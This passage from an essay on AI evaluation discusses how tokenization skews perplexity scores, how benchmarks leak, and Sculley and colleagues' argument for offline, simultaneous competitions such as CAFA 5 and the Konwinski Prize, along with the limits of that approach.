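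The average also depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file add up to 300. With 1,000 tokens the score is 0.30, but a model that cuts the file into 900 tokens and predicts the whole file equally well scores 0.33. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this effect. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for GPT-4o's change of token system. That change came long before 2026, so it can't by itself explain the recent acceleration.

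The held-out set is small, and the score covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, which thezvi attributes to progress in later stages of training. The score is therefore a poor measure of what a finished model can do. It is also hard to compare companies with it, because a competitor would need the private code to run the test, and sharing the code would end its privacy.

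### The case for competitions

Sculley and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a test counts as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. By this rule, a published benchmark can't stay both repeatable and trustworthy. A private test also counts as leaked if the researcher has to send the questions to a company's servers. Sculley and colleagues recommend competitions in which all teams face a new task at the same time. The organiser keeps the test data hidden and runs the submitted models on computers without network access.

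The best protection is to collect the predictions, or the models themselves, before anyone has the answers. In the CAFA 5 competition, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had determined it, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. For the Konwinski Prize, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software faults reported in the meantime. Testing all the models at the same time also makes the comparison fair, because no team can study the questions after seeing another team's results.

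Most of the people making this case worked at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that runs such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they openly acknowledge how often competitions have leaked. In a competition on finding artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so entrants could read the answers from the files' timestamps. In a competition on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. Sculley and colleagues reply that thousands of competitors find such faults quickly, whereas a fault in an ordinary benchmark may go unnoticed.

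A competition deadline also excludes later models. They answer that combining Kaggle submissions has rarely improved much on the best one, so competitions extract nearly all the signal in the data. But this shows only that combining the methods available at the time added little. A method invented a year later might do much better. Comparing it with the old winners would require either the old test, which may have leaked by then, or a new one with all the old models entered again.

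Requiring models to run offline excludes any model whose developer won't share it, including many of the strongest. Organizers who let these models answer over the internet have to trust the companies not to keep the questions. Even when the answers are new, the inputs may resemble earlier data. A protein in CAFA 5, for example, may have had close relatives with known functions, which a nearest-neighbour baseline could use just as it does under a random split.

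Sculley and colleagues want tests in which no question is too similar to anything the model has been exposed to, because they regard performance on new tasks as the aim of generative AI. But a loan office whose applications mostly repeat earlier ones would learn more by recording the model's predictions on next month's applications before the outcomes are known than by using such a test.
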